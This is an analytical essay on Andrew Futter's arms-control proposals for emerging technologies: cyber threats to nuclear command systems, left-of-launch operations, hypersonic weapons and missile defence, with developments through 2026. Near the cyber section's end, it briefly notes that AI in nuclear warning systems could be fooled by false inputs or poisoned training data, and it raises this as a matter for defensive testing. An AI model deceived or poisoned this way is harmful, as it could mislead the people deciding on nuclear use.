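# Andrew Futter's proposals for arms control and nuclear risk reduction for emerging technologies

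## The risks Futter sees and what he means by arms control

Andrew Futter, Professor of International Politics at the University of Leicester in England, writes about how new technology changes the danger of nuclear war and how governments could limit that danger. He joined Leicester in 2012 and has led a five-year research project there, Towards a Third Nuclear Age, funded by the European Research Council, according to his university staff profile, *Professor Andrew Futter*. Most of his proposals date from 2016 to 2022. They include bans on particular weapons, pauses in particular activities, shared rules of behaviour and regular talks between rivals, and he does not try to combine them in a single treaty. He explains his reasoning mainly in two papers from 2022, a 2021 paper for European policymakers, and a 2021 article with Benjamin Zala, who was then at the Australian National University.

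### Second strikes and strategic stability

Nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation. A government considering a nuclear attack must expect that enough of the victim's weapons will survive to hit back. Specialists call this surviving force a secure second strike. States protect it mostly by hiding weapons on submarines at sea and on launchers that move by road or rail. An attacker that cannot reliably find these submarines and launchers has little to gain from striking first. Strategic stability exists when no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike early or to race for more weapons.

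One odd consequence is that missile defences can be dangerous. In *Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology*, a paper for European policymakers, Futter (2021) gives the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their national missile defences. The reasoning was that two countries have less cause for an arms race if both remain vulnerable to retaliation. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

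Retaliation also requires someone who can order it, because surviving missiles cannot deter an attack if the order to fire cannot reach them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, warning sensors, computers and communications links that a state uses to watch for attack, keep control of its weapons and order their use.

For most of the nuclear era, only nuclear weapons could seriously threaten a state's nuclear forces. Futter and Zala (2021), in *Strategic non-nuclear weapons and the onset of a Third Nuclear Age*, argue that this is ending. They use "strategic non-nuclear weapons" to mean conventional missiles, missile defences, cyber tools and anti-satellite weapons that can threaten or blunt nuclear forces, and they expect these to shape nuclear politics as much as nuclear weapons do. In their scheme, the First Nuclear Age was the Cold War. In the Second,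 from about 1990, attention moved to "rogue states" and terrorists, especially in Washington. The United States built missile defences and precise conventional weapons with those enemies in mind, but Russia and China worried about what they meant for their own arsenals. The Third Nuclear Age combines the technology of the Second with the great-power rivalry of the First. Futter and Zala acknowledge that the scheme is rough and makes most sense from a Western point of view. They use it because such labels, once officials believe in them, affect what governments buy and which agreements they leave.

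### How nuclear forces come to look vulnerable

In *Deterrence, Disruptive Technology and Disarmament in the Third Nuclear Age*, Futter (2022) names three military missions that technology is changing. Counterforce, or attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons, gets easier as sensors and data processing improve and conventional warheads become accurate enough to do what once took a large nuclear blast. Attackers gain more ways to break into command systems as states digitise them. Missile defence now includes both shooting missiles down in flight and "left of launch" operations, which stop missiles before they are fired, for example by interfering with their software.

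The worry is that these technologies could be used together. Better sensors would find hidden launchers, precise conventional missiles would destroy many of them, hacking would block launch orders or blind early warning, and missile defences would intercept whatever was still launched. Suppose a country has 100 warheads and its rival can intercept 15. That defence would hardly matter against the full arsenal, but it could stop all 10 warheads left after a first strike had knocked out 90. None of these steps requires a nuclear weapon, so the moral and political taboo on nuclear use would not restrain a leader in the same way.

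In 2021, Futter and Zala wrote that such an attack was not yet technically feasible and might never be. They argue that fear of one is itself a risk, because governments plan against what a rival might have in ten years. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary under President Kennedy, admitted he had done this with Soviet forces. A state that doubts its second-strike capability may build more warheads, keep them at higher alert, or conclude in a crisis that it must use them before it loses them.

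There is some evidence that this is happening. Futter points out that Russia and China have both linked the modernisation and growth of their arsenals to American missile defences and precision weapons. He also says that the stated justification for buying an American weapon is not necessarily the cause. The same caution ought to apply to Russian and Chinese explanations of their own programmes.

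The other main risk Futter sees is confusion between nuclear and conventional operations. The same missile may carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the same satellite may support both kinds of operation. China mixes its nuclear and conventional forces, which Futter interprets as a way to complicate an adversary's decisions in a crisis. A limited conventional strike can then look like the start of an attempt to disarm the other side, and faster weapons and large amounts of real-time information leave leaders less time to tell the difference.

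Futter argues, however, that deterrence is undermined by decisions about what to build, where to deploy it and whom to target, not by technology itself. In the abstract of his 2022 *Survival* article, *Disruptive technology and nuclear risks*, he writes that the dangers remain "fundamentally political". The 2021 paper warns European officials against worst-case thinking and describes several of the supposedly revolutionary challenges as marginal or old. For instance, many ordinary ballistic missiles already fly at hypersonic speed.

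This is slightly at odds with the claim in Futter's article with Zala that states facing an uncertain future will assume the worst anyway. The two views can be partly reconciled, because if exaggerated fear helps cause arms racing, better information and regular talks reduce the danger even when no state gives up a weapon. But some of the fear is reasonable, since a Chinese planner who assumes that American interceptors will improve is probably right.

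### Arms control as a toolkit

Futter uses "arms control" to mean any step, formal or informal, joint or unilateral, that makes war less likely or less destructive. This is much wider than the treaties to cut warheads that many people associate with the term. He takes the idea from *Strategy and Arms Control*, a 1961 book by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. *Does Arms Control Have a Future?*, a chapter in a textbook on the subject, lists their three aims for arms control as making war less likely, cutting the cost of preparing for it, and limiting its scope and violence if it comes. Smaller arsenals might serve any of these aims but are not one of them.

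Futter counts a wide range of measures as arms control, including limits on the number of weapons and on where states deploy them, codes of conduct, data exchanges, and advance notice of launches and exercises. Unwritten understandings can also count, as can bargains in which each side limits a different kind of weapon. So can simple declarations, such as the January 2022 joint statement in which the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France rejected the idea of fighting a nuclear war. Futter and Zala add lower alert levels, more reliable early warning and a hotline linking all nuclear-armed states, all meant to allow more time before anyone fires. They also consider a unilateral American freeze on strategic non-nuclear weapons. They think it extremely unlikely if its purpose is to let others catch up, but "at least thinkable" if Washington sees it as a way to avoid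 an expensive arms race.

This breadth involves a trade-off, which Péczeli (2024) describes in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*. Binding treaties allow inspections and give states legal means to pursue violators, but they take years to negotiate and need ratification. Informal commitments are quicker to make and easier to adapt when the technology changes, but governments can drop them overnight and violations are harder to detect. Péczeli, a senior fellow at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, still thinks informal tools suit much of this technology, since inspectors cannot count software. That supports Futter's choice of instruments, but it also means that many of his proposals would depend on trust or the fear of retaliation in kind.

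### Starting from pathways to nuclear use

The 2021 paper makes seven recommendations to European policymakers. The sixth is to start from pathways to escalation and nuclear use, rather than analyse technologies one at a time or sort the risks into "domains" such as space and cyber. A pathway is a sequence of events that could end in a nuclear strike.

In a conventional war between two nuclear powers, one side might disable the other's satellites because they guide conventional missiles. If some of those satellites also help to warn of nuclear attack, the victim cannot tell whether it lost that warning by accident or as the first move of a disarming strike, and it has perhaps minutes to decide how to respond. A treaty banning one type of anti-satellite rocket would do little to prevent this, since a laser, a jammer or malware could also disable the satellites. Someone who starts from this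 sequence of events might instead try to interrupt it with a promise to leave early-warning satellites alone, a working hotline, or nuclear forces that don't have to be launched immediately.

Futter and Zala give two reasons for working this way. Many of the weapons have several uses, so a rule about the object does little to address the threat. The weapons also interact. For example, the effect of a cap on missile defences depends on whether their owner can attack the other side's launchers first.

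The argument is persuasive, though Futter does not follow it very far. Five of the other six recommendations each address a particular technology, covering hypersonic weapons, missile defence, autonomous nuclear-armed systems, space weapons and cyber operations. This is practical, because diplomats can write a rule about an object or an act more easily than one about a chain of misunderstandings. Pathways are perhaps best understood as his way of deciding which rules matter most.

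### Restraint or disarmament

In 2021 Futter and Zala described four possible futures: the major powers all race one another, one of them gains a temporary advantage, they restrain themselves, or non-nuclear weapons take over the role of nuclear ones. They judged a race the most likely and restraint the least dangerous. In his 2022 papers, Futter presented the last two futures as alternative routes.

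The first route keeps the present order and manages it. The United States, Russia, China and India would limit disruptive weapons and stop seeking advantage over one another, while keeping nuclear deterrence central. The second route would use the disruption to get rid of nuclear weapons. It draws partly on moral and legal pressure, above all the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021 without any nuclear-armed member. It also draws on technology, through three mechanisms that Futter (2022) describes in *Mapping The Emerging Strategic Stability And Arms Control Landscape*.

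Most simply, conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones. If they become more usable and more credible for some tasks, a major power may stop needing nuclear weapons for those tasks and cut its arsenal without waiting for other states. A state may also lose confidence in its nuclear forces if others can find and disable them, and decide they are not worth the cost. Finally, non-nuclear weapons might discourage states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, because a small arsenal would be hard to build and harder to protect, and because these states might prefer conventional deterrence in the first place. The April 2022 paper cites South Korea's interest in conventional strikes against North Korean nuclear forces as an example.

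The vulnerability mechanism is the doubtful one because it relies on the same loss of confidence that, in Futter's own diagnosis, drives states to build more weapons and fire them sooner. Russia and China have so far responded to that loss of confidence with new and larger forces. Futter and Zala rated this future the least likely of the four, and thought it would require adversaries to test and deploy in step with each other. The effect on newcomers is easier to believe, but it could occur during an arms race and would not remove any existing warheads.

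Futter expects little from nuclear reductions. In *Towards a Third Nuclear Age*, a February 2021 essay for the Valdai Discussion Club in Russia, he wrote that the thirty-year fall in global stockpiles had probably ended for the time being. By July 2022 he was suggesting that the world may have to accept a "temporary suspension" of reductions while it manages current dangers, but he gave no condition for resuming reductions.

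Scholars in what Futter calls critical nuclear studies, among them Nick Ritchie and Kjølv Egeland, would challenge him on this point. They question the ideas that sustain nuclear weapons, including the assumption that these weapons will always exist, which Benoît Pelopidas calls "nuclear eternity". In this view, hotlines and codes of conduct help nuclear weapons last by making them easier to live with. Futter partly agrees. He writes that restraint tacitly accepts business as usual, that the two approaches are not complementary, and that he would rather promote education and informed debate than choose between them.

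Futter's policy work nonetheless favors the first route, which covers nearly everything he asks governments to do. The conflict also looks weaker for single measures than for whole strategies. For example, a state can promise not to hack its rival's command systems without committing to keep its own warheads. The conflict is more serious for an open-ended halt to reductions, and the critics have a point there.

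Objections also come from the opposite side. Cooper (2021), in *Arms Control for the Third Nuclear Age*, uses the same label as Futter but wants American arms control to put deterrence ahead of disarmament. Péczeli, like Futter, goes back to Schelling and Halperin, but she concludes that great powers have often used arms control to lock in their advantages, and that agreements on new technology should limit competition without trying to end it. She would restrict the most destabilising uses of the technology but not its development.

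She and Futter often reach similar positions on particular measures, but they differ over what governments will give up. His first route requires the major powers to forgo strategic advantage, which her route assumes they will not do. The record since 2021 supports her assumption and suggests that his narrower proposals, which do not require any state to give up a military lead, are more likely to succeed.

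### Work since 2022

Futter's later publications focus more on what different actors want from the nuclear order. In *The return of nuclear great power politics*, Futter and Zala (2024) describe a world whose leading powers all have nuclear weapons, including non-aligned India. They look for lessons on managing this world in the older, many-sided balance of power as well as in the Cold War.

In *The Global Third Nuclear Age*, Futter, Castelli and colleagues (2025) sort twenty countries into four groups with clashing visions of the future: "Nuclear Traditionalists", "Technological Transformers", "Hedgers and Balancers" and "Activists and Protestors". The 2022 routes are recognisable in these groups, with South Korea and Japan among the transformers and Austria and South Africa among the activists. Of the four powers whose restraint Futter wanted, the United States and Russia are traditionalists,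 while China and India are hedgers. *The Nuclear Article of Faith* (2025), a review from the Russian think tank PIR Center, criticised the book for an unclear sorting method and for being too idealistic about putting its ideas into practice. The review endorsed the book's view that political decisions, often by small elites, make the nuclear order, the same position Futter held in 2021.

His tone has darkened, however. In 2021 he and Zala wrote that the world was on the cusp of a Third Nuclear Age, but that it was "entirely avoidable". According to the publisher's description of his Oxford University Press book, *The Third Nuclear Age* (Futter, 2026), the world is already in that age, partly because of a breakdown in arms control.

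## A ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems

Between 2016 and 2021, Futter proposed several times that states promise not to hack each other's nuclear command and control. He usually calls this a moratorium, meaning a declared pause that needs no treaty or inspectors. The idea predated him, and when he first proposed it he cited a 2014 report by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, on the risks of American dependence on computers.

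Futter's proposals differ in which states they address. Futter (2016), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, urged the leaders of all nuclear-armed states to start discussing the problem and suggested that their talks might lead to a set of moratoria. The same summer, writing for an American audience, Futter (2016), in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, asked the United States to approach the other nuclear-armed states and to renounce or at least limit such attacks itself. He repeated the argument in his 2018 book, *Hacking the Bomb*, and in a November 2018 paper for the Valdai Discussion Club, *Why we must prohibit cyberattacks on nuclear systems*. In *Hacking The Bomb*, a set of slides based on the book, Futter presents the moratorium as a rule that would benefit everyone and names no particular states.

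In *Managing the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, a brief for the European Leadership Network, Futter (2019) went as far as proposing a convention to protect nuclear weapons and their associated systems. If that proved too ambitious, states could at least warn publicly about the danger of attacking them. In 2021, Futter made a smaller request, asking European leaders to encourage Russia and the United States, and possibly other nuclear-armed states, to consider a moratorium.

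### Disabling and enabling attacks

Futter sorts attacks by what the attacker wants. A disabling attack stops nuclear weapons from working, or makes their owner doubt that they will work. An enabling attack causes a launch or an explosion, or worsens a crisis until a government orders a launch. He expects states to attempt disabling attacks, since a state gains if its enemy's missiles fail, and thinks terrorists would be more interested in enabling ones. Protecting against one kind of attack can weaken protection against the other. Extra locks on a missile make an unauthorised launch harder, but they also give a hacker more ways to block an authorised one. In 2016 Futter thought that the United States and Russia cared more about being able to fire than about keeping intruders from causing a launch.

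He also separates direct from indirect attacks. In a direct attack, the hacker gets malware into the weapon or its command network. States usually "air-gap" these networks, physically separating them from outside ones, but this does not fully protect them. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably crossed an air gap on a USB stick carried by an unwitting employee. British officials told Futter that nobody can hack a Trident submarine on patrol. He replied that people have to write its software and that crews regularly update it in port.

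In an indirect attack, the hacker corrupts the data or deceives the people that the command system depends on, rather than attacking the system itself. A false radar track, for example, could do as much harm as malware in a launch computer.

A moratorium between governments would cover only part of the cyber threat to nuclear command systems. It would not bind terrorists, and false data might enter through a system that nobody thinks of as nuclear. It would work best against direct, disabling attacks by states, and the United States has openly discussed using very similar attacks.

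### The case against left of launch

In April 2016 Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the United States needed ways to defeat missiles before launch. This appealed because missile threats were growing more varied and Washington could not afford enough interceptors to meet them all. Admiral Archer Macy, a former head of the Pentagon's missile defence organisation, said, "We cannot simply play catch." American hackers may already have tried this approach against North Korea, where several missile tests failed, although Futter says details are scarce.

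Futter has four objections to these attacks. One is that the attacker has to plant malware beforehand, often long before any war. An interceptor does nothing until an enemy fires, but malware must already be in place by then, so a mission described as defence begins with an intrusion. If the other side finds the malware, the discovery could start the crisis the malware was meant to help with.

Intruders may also cause effects they did not intend, because they rarely understand a foreign command system fully and code meant for one part of it can spread to another. Futter worries most about this when a state keeps its weapons on high alert, since there would be little time to correct an error.

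American malware also creates uncertainty because Russia and China cannot count it or tell which country it is meant for, whereas they can count American interceptors, estimate how well they work and build enough missiles to overwhelm them. The United States may intend to use the malware only against North Korea, but it has no good way to prove that.

Left-of-launch operations can look like preparation for a disarming strike, or like a way to coerce a rival by threatening one. Futter considers it highly unlikely that the United States could or would disarm Russia or China in this way, but he expects both to react the same way they have reacted to American interceptors and precision weapons. He also predicts that other states would copy the American practice.

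The uncertainty objection is probably the strongest, but it also points to a problem with the moratorium. If China cannot measure American hacking tools, it cannot confirm that the United States has given them up.

### Four principles of cyber arms control

In *What does cyber arms control look like?*, Futter (2020) set out four principles for agreements on computer attacks in general. These principles explain why he chose this kind of promise.

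Futter begins with definitions, because negotiators who have not agreed on their terms will misunderstand each other. Governments use "cyber" for everything from credit card fraud to sabotage and propaganda, and Russia and China tend to speak of "information" instead. He would leave crime and nuisance hacking to the police and reserve arms control for operations that directly damage or disrupt systems. This makes the problem manageable but leaves out much of the indirect threat, since a campaign of false information need not involve a military computer.

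His next principle is that the results will look quite different from nuclear arms control. Nuclear weapons are large and countable, and governments display them to deter attacks, while hacking tools are secret and may stop working once the victim knows about them. Private companies and individuals also matter far more here than they did with missiles. He thinks better models may be the Geneva Conventions or the international effort to keep nuclear material from terrorists, in which states improved security and built shared norms before attempting anything more formal.

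Futter's third principle, to mix formal and informal measures, applies his broad view of arms control to hacking. He even counts a public threat to retaliate for attacks on nuclear command systems as arms control, because it makes clear to others that such attacks are unacceptable.

The last is to make narrow agreements on single problems, starting from what the important states might be willing to give up. Here Futter argues for putting targets off limits instead of banning or counting weapons. Limits on missiles work because missiles of the same type are much alike and inspectors can look at them. Malware is often written for a particular machine, its owner can copy it freely, and the same code may serve for spying, testing one's own defences or attack. Declaring a stockpile of malware would make it useless. A rule to leave nuclear command systems alone avoids these problems because it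 applies whether the intruder uses a new program, a stolen password or a bribed technician.

The ban requires states to agree on what belongs to a nuclear command system. They could fairly easily agree to include early-warning computers and the links that carry launch orders, but would find it harder to classify a communications satellite that also carries ordinary military traffic.

### Simple, secure and separate

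Futter does not want states to rely on their rivals' promises. Taheran (2018) reports in *December 2018 Books of Note* that Futter's book closes with the principle that nuclear systems should be simple, secure and separate.

Modernisation usually makes command systems more complex. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) explains that militaries adopt digital technology in their command networks for efficiency and reliability, which makes cybersecurity a pressing concern. Older equipment can be safer. In 2013 General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that some American command links were point-to-point and hard-wired, which made outside interference very difficult. A former official told Futter that Britain's nuclear firing chain was protected "precisely because it is so outdated". Futter recommends that governments not assume a more complex replacement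 is better, though he does not recommend letting equipment decay.

For security, he recommends regular "red teaming", in which a government hires experts to break into its own systems, along with outside audits and better-trained staff. Much of the rest is what he calls cyber hygiene, such as not opening infected emails or plugging in unknown drives. Separation means giving nuclear forces their own command systems, apart from those that run conventional operations. Separate systems cost more than shared ones, which is presumably why states use shared systems.

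Lieutenant General Rajeev Sabherwal of the Indian Army's signals corps praised Futter's research in a review also titled *Hacking the Bomb* (Sabherwal, 2019), but complained that the recommendations stay largely within the cyber field and offer nothing concrete to nuclear policymakers. That seems a little harsh, since separating command systems is a nuclear policy decision, and in 2016 Futter also suggested lower alert levels and longer launch times. But he doesn't say which systems a state should separate first, or what it should give up to do so.

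### Malware in a shared network

Suppose that during a naval standoff between the United States and China, a Chinese technician finds unfamiliar code on a server that relays orders to both conventional and nuclear missile brigades. Acton (2018) calls this mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities "entanglement". In 2016 Futter wrote that China was thought to share parts of its command system between nuclear and conventional forces, and that the United States would probably do the same.

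The code copies messages and sends them out, which is useful both to a spy and to an attacker at an early stage. The makers of Stuxnet had to monitor and map the Iranian plant before their malware could break anything. Whoever can copy messages from the Chinese server may also be able to install a second program that blocks them. The technician can work out what the code has done so far, but not what its operator meant to do next.

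The location of the code does not prove that the intruder was targeting nuclear forces, because the intruder may have cared only about the conventional brigades. Another state or a terrorist group could also have planted the code and made it look American, and investigators may need weeks to find out. Meanwhile, Chinese leaders have to consider that they may not have found all of the code. They might move launchers out of their bases or give local commanders more authority. U.S. officials could see either step as preparation for a nuclear attack.

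If both governments had declared a moratorium years earlier, the code might never have been there. American planners would have had to treat the server as off limits, or find someone senior enough to approve breaking a public promise. Beijing would also have a recognised rule to cite when it demanded an explanation. But Beijing could not use the moratorium to identify the intruder or prove that an American denial was true. The moratorium could even make the discovery more alarming, since the code would look like a deliberate violation.

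Whether the promise covers spying is important, and Futter is not consistent about it. His slides propose an agreement not to "attack" nuclear command systems. The 2021 recommendation covers computer network operations, his preferred term for most of what others call cyber. His 2016 definition of the term includes espionage. But in the 2019 and 2020 briefs, he wrote that states may have to tolerate some digital spying to deal with worse dangers.

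A ban on attacks alone would not help the technician, who cannot tell preparation for an attack from espionage. A ban on all intrusion would help, but it would require intelligence agencies to stop watching the weapons they most want to watch. Some of that surveillance can reassure a government that its rival is not about to fire. The broader ban would therefore do more good in this crisis but be much harder to negotiate. Separating nuclear and conventional networks would help under either ban, because code found in a purely conventional system would be an ordinary intelligence problem.

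### Objections and replies

In a 2018 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan asked why no cyber arms control agreements exist. They cited the difficulty of measuring capabilities, predicting the effects of an attack, monitoring compliance and punishing violators. Futter accepts these problems but replies that nuclear arms control did not look easy at the start either, and that parts of the US government opposed it then too.

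The comparison is limited because Cold War negotiators could rely on satellite photographs of missile silos, and nothing similar exists for malware. Futter has a better answer on attribution, or identifying an attacker. He says it depends on time and forensic skill and is not simply possible or impossible. A state that breaks the promise in peacetime therefore risks exposure months later. That risk may discourage some violations, but such slow attribution is little use to leaders who have an hour to decide how to respond.

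Without inspectors or courts, the moratorium would depend on states' self-interest. States might comply because they fear retaliation against their own command systems, or because interfering with a nuclear-armed rival's weapons is dangerous even without a ban. The promise may therefore add little to the caution states already have, though it might clarify which operations are off limits and give officials who oppose a risky operation an argument to use inside their own government.

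Supporters of left-of-launch operations object that the moratorium would give up a useful defence. If North Korea were about to fire a nuclear missile at Seoul, few people would want an American president to refrain from disabling it. Futter concedes that these operations might let Washington slow or cap its deployment of interceptors. But he replies that the American lead in hacking may not last, and that US nuclear forces, which increasingly depend on networked software, would suffer if everyone adopted the practice.

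This argument is reasonable for Russia and China but weaker for North Korea, which is far less able to respond in kind. The narrower 2021 proposal partly avoids this problem, because a promise between the United States and Russia would not cover North Korea. Russia would still have to believe that cyber tools built for use against North Korea would not work on Russian missiles.

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at Cambridge, argues in *Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention* (2018) that governments should be more ambitious. She accepts that verification and rapid technical change are real obstacles, but argues that negotiators have overcome comparable ones in other fields. She also disputes the common view that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, and thinks the strength of defence makes an agreement more feasible. Futter finds an all-purpose treaty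 hard to imagine, partly because nobody agrees on what it would cover. When Russia and the United States began discussing the subject, Russia wanted a treaty and the United States wanted closer police cooperation. Futter suspects that some of both is needed.

### Developments to 2026

No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have declared the moratorium. The United States and Russia discussed the subject in their strategic stability talks. After the September 2021 round, a US official said that the link between cyber operations and nuclear weapons was at the centre of the cyber discussion, according to Young Deep Cuts' *"Hacking" Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (2022). The United States broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Non-government experts from the two countries had been meeting since 2019, at first in Moscow and then online, and their proposals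 appeared in *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. Futter belonged to NTI's task force on the subject.

UN member states agreed in July 2025 to replace their temporary working group on cyber security with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. It inherits voluntary norms from 2015, including one against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. None of these norms explicitly mentions nuclear command systems.

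The United States has become more open about hacking in military operations. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited Cyber Command with supporting the June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Neither country has nuclear weapons, so these operations would not have broken a moratorium among nuclear-armed states. The Arms Control Association's *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes?* describes a more relevant case, the extensive American efforts to get into the nuclear command systems of Russia, China and North Korea. In 2018 the United States listed cyberattacks on its own command systems among the acts that might bring a nuclear response. Futter defines arms control broadly enough to include that warning, though it is not the kind he was hoping for.

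Fail-safe reviews have made more progress. In such a review, a government checks its own safeguards against the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. The US defence act for 2022 requires one, according to NTI, which has campaigned for other nuclear-armed states to follow. The reviews fit Futter's advice on testing and security. A state can begin one without a rival's agreement and keep the findings secret, although the rival then gets little reassurance.

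Any such review now needs to cover artificial intelligence in warning and planning systems. In 2021 Futter warned that hackers could deceive AI with false inputs or corrupt its training data, and that the risk would probably grow as the systems became more sophisticated. A model trained on corrupted data may contain no planted code, so reviewers would also have to feed it false signals and see how it responds. These tests would be needed even if states pledged to keep humans in control of launches, because the people in control would see the same corrupted output.

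## Limits on hypersonic missiles, missile defence and anti-satellite weapons

Three of the seven recommendations in Futter's 2021 paper cover hypersonic missiles, missile defence and attacks on satellites. Other states can observe and often count the weapons involved, unlike malware.

### Hypersonic missiles

Futter defines hypersonic missiles as those that fly faster than five times the speed of sound (about 6,200 kilometres per hour) and can manoeuvre in flight. A hypersonic glide vehicle, such as Russia's Avangard or China's DF-ZF, is launched on a rocket like a ballistic warhead, but then glides through the upper atmosphere at an altitude of about 30 kilometres instead of arcing through space. A hypersonic cruise missile, such as Russia's Zircon, flies at about 20 kilometres and is powered by a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel using the air rushing through it.

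The low flight path matters most to a country that relies on ground radar, because radar cannot detect objects hidden by the curve of the Earth. A radar at sea level first detects a glider flying at an altitude of 30 kilometres when it is roughly 600 kilometres away, which leaves three or four minutes of warning if the glider is travelling at ten times the speed of sound. The same radar could detect a ballistic warhead at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres from about 3,700 kilometres away. A country with infrared satellites loses much less warning, because the satellites detect the heat of either weapon's launch.

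Futter thinks people overstate the novelty of hypersonic missiles. The American Minuteman III, a ballistic missile, can exceed fifteen times the speed of sound, and some ballistic warheads can already manoeuvre. Hypersonic gliders slow down as they turn and descend, so defences close to the target may have a better chance against them than against a ballistic warhead. A nuclear-armed glider that gets past missile defences might even strengthen deterrence. Futter worries more about accurate, conventionally armed gliders that could destroy nuclear launchers, and about missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, though ballistic missiles raise both problems too.

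Futter wants European leaders to encourage Russia and the United States to keep limiting their deployed nuclear forces and to include hypersonic weapons in those limits. He says every state developing hypersonic weapons should keep nuclear and conventional versions separate, distinguish tactical from strategic uses and, where possible, lengthen the time it takes to launch them. He also suggests "serious thought" about an agreement not to deploy hypersonic weapons in Europe, modelled on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

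The proposed European ban is hard to reconcile with Futter's own analysis. If a glider is only a somewhat better ballistic missile, banning gliders but not ballistic missiles does little to protect a city within range of both. The INF Treaty avoided this problem by banning missiles according to their range, whatever their speed. A European ban would also not cover missiles based just east of the Urals, outside Europe, and one with a range of 3,500 kilometres could reach Berlin from there. Negotiators in the 1980s faced the same problem with mobile Soviet missiles, so they made their ban worldwide.

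Longer launch times would make fast conventional missiles less useful to armed forces, which want them largely for striking targets that may soon move.

Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021) are more selective about what to count in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They would apply treaty limits to any future ship- or submarine-launched glide missiles only if these were nuclear-armed, because they consider limits on conventional ones unworkable. Instead, Russia and the United States would exchange confidential figures twice a year on their deployed sea-launched cruise missiles and conventional glide missiles. The exchange would not require either side to give up weapons or reveal what any particular ship carried. Futter recognises that some hypersonic weapons would need separate agreements but does not design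 them.

### After New START

When Futter's paper appeared in March 2021, the United States and Russia had just extended New START, the 2010 treaty that capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The treaty already covered some of the weapons he wanted to limit, since Russia counted its Avangard hypersonic missiles under it. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

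The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump let it lapse without trying to negotiate a successor and turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting its central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

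Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. This might be an opening for talks, but a single omission is weak evidence that China's policy has changed.

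In Europe, Russia has done nearly the reverse of what Futter asked. Its Oreshnik is a ballistic missile that can carry up to six nuclear warheads or metal darts, probably to a range of about 3,500 kilometres. Russia fired one with inert darts at a factory in Dnipro, Ukraine, in November 2024. A year later, *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis et al., 2025) used satellite images to identify a likely base five kilometres from the Russian border. *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat* (Murdoch, 2026) cites Ukraine's intelligence chief as saying that units of the Oreshnik brigade were in Belarus by September 2026. Belarus's foreign minister called the deployment a forced response to the militarisation of EU countries (Lenta.ru, *Размещение «Орешника» в Белоруссии*, 2026). A European ban limited to gliders and hypersonic cruise missiles would not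 have covered the Oreshnik, even though it has both nuclear and conventional roles and is based close to its targets.

Russia declared a moratorium on such deployments after the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile. Putin promised not to be the first to station missiles of this class in Europe. NATO dismissed the promise because it believed the cruise missile was already there, and Russia formally ended the moratorium in August 2025. This is a discouraging precedent for Futter's preferred instrument, because without inspections the two sides never agreed on whether Russia was keeping its word.

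NATO declared in June 2021 that it had no intention of putting land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, as Gould (2021) had predicted in *NATO members set to say they won't deploy land-based nukes in Europe*. In 2024, however, the United States and Germany announced that conventional American missiles would go to Germany from 2026, starting with Tomahawk cruise missiles and later including hypersonic missiles. The Trump administration then backed away from the plan. According to Ifeng's *惊人的反转！美国被曝因担忧俄方反应，将取消美德重要合作* (2026), Politico reported that officials feared Russian retaliation and may also have worried about missile stocks depleted by the Iran war. If fear of retaliation was the real reason, the United States showed some of the restraint Futter wanted, but Russia gave nothing in return.

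It also did not last long. Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced in July that Germany would buy Tomahawks and station them itself, according to Reuters' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). Aviation Week's *Europe Races to Close Deep-Strike Gaps* lists hypersonic missiles among the weapons that European states are now considering. In 2021 Futter thought Europe could lead on limiting these weapons, partly because its own research was not for nuclear use. An agreement to keep them out of Europe would now require European governments to give up an option they want.

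### Missile defence

Some types of missile defence threaten a rival's second strike more than others. The American Patriot protects a small area against short-range missiles and, in Futter's view, does not affect strategic stability, whereas a system that covers a whole country does. The American Aegis system falls in between, because some of its interceptors might be able to help defend the United States itself.

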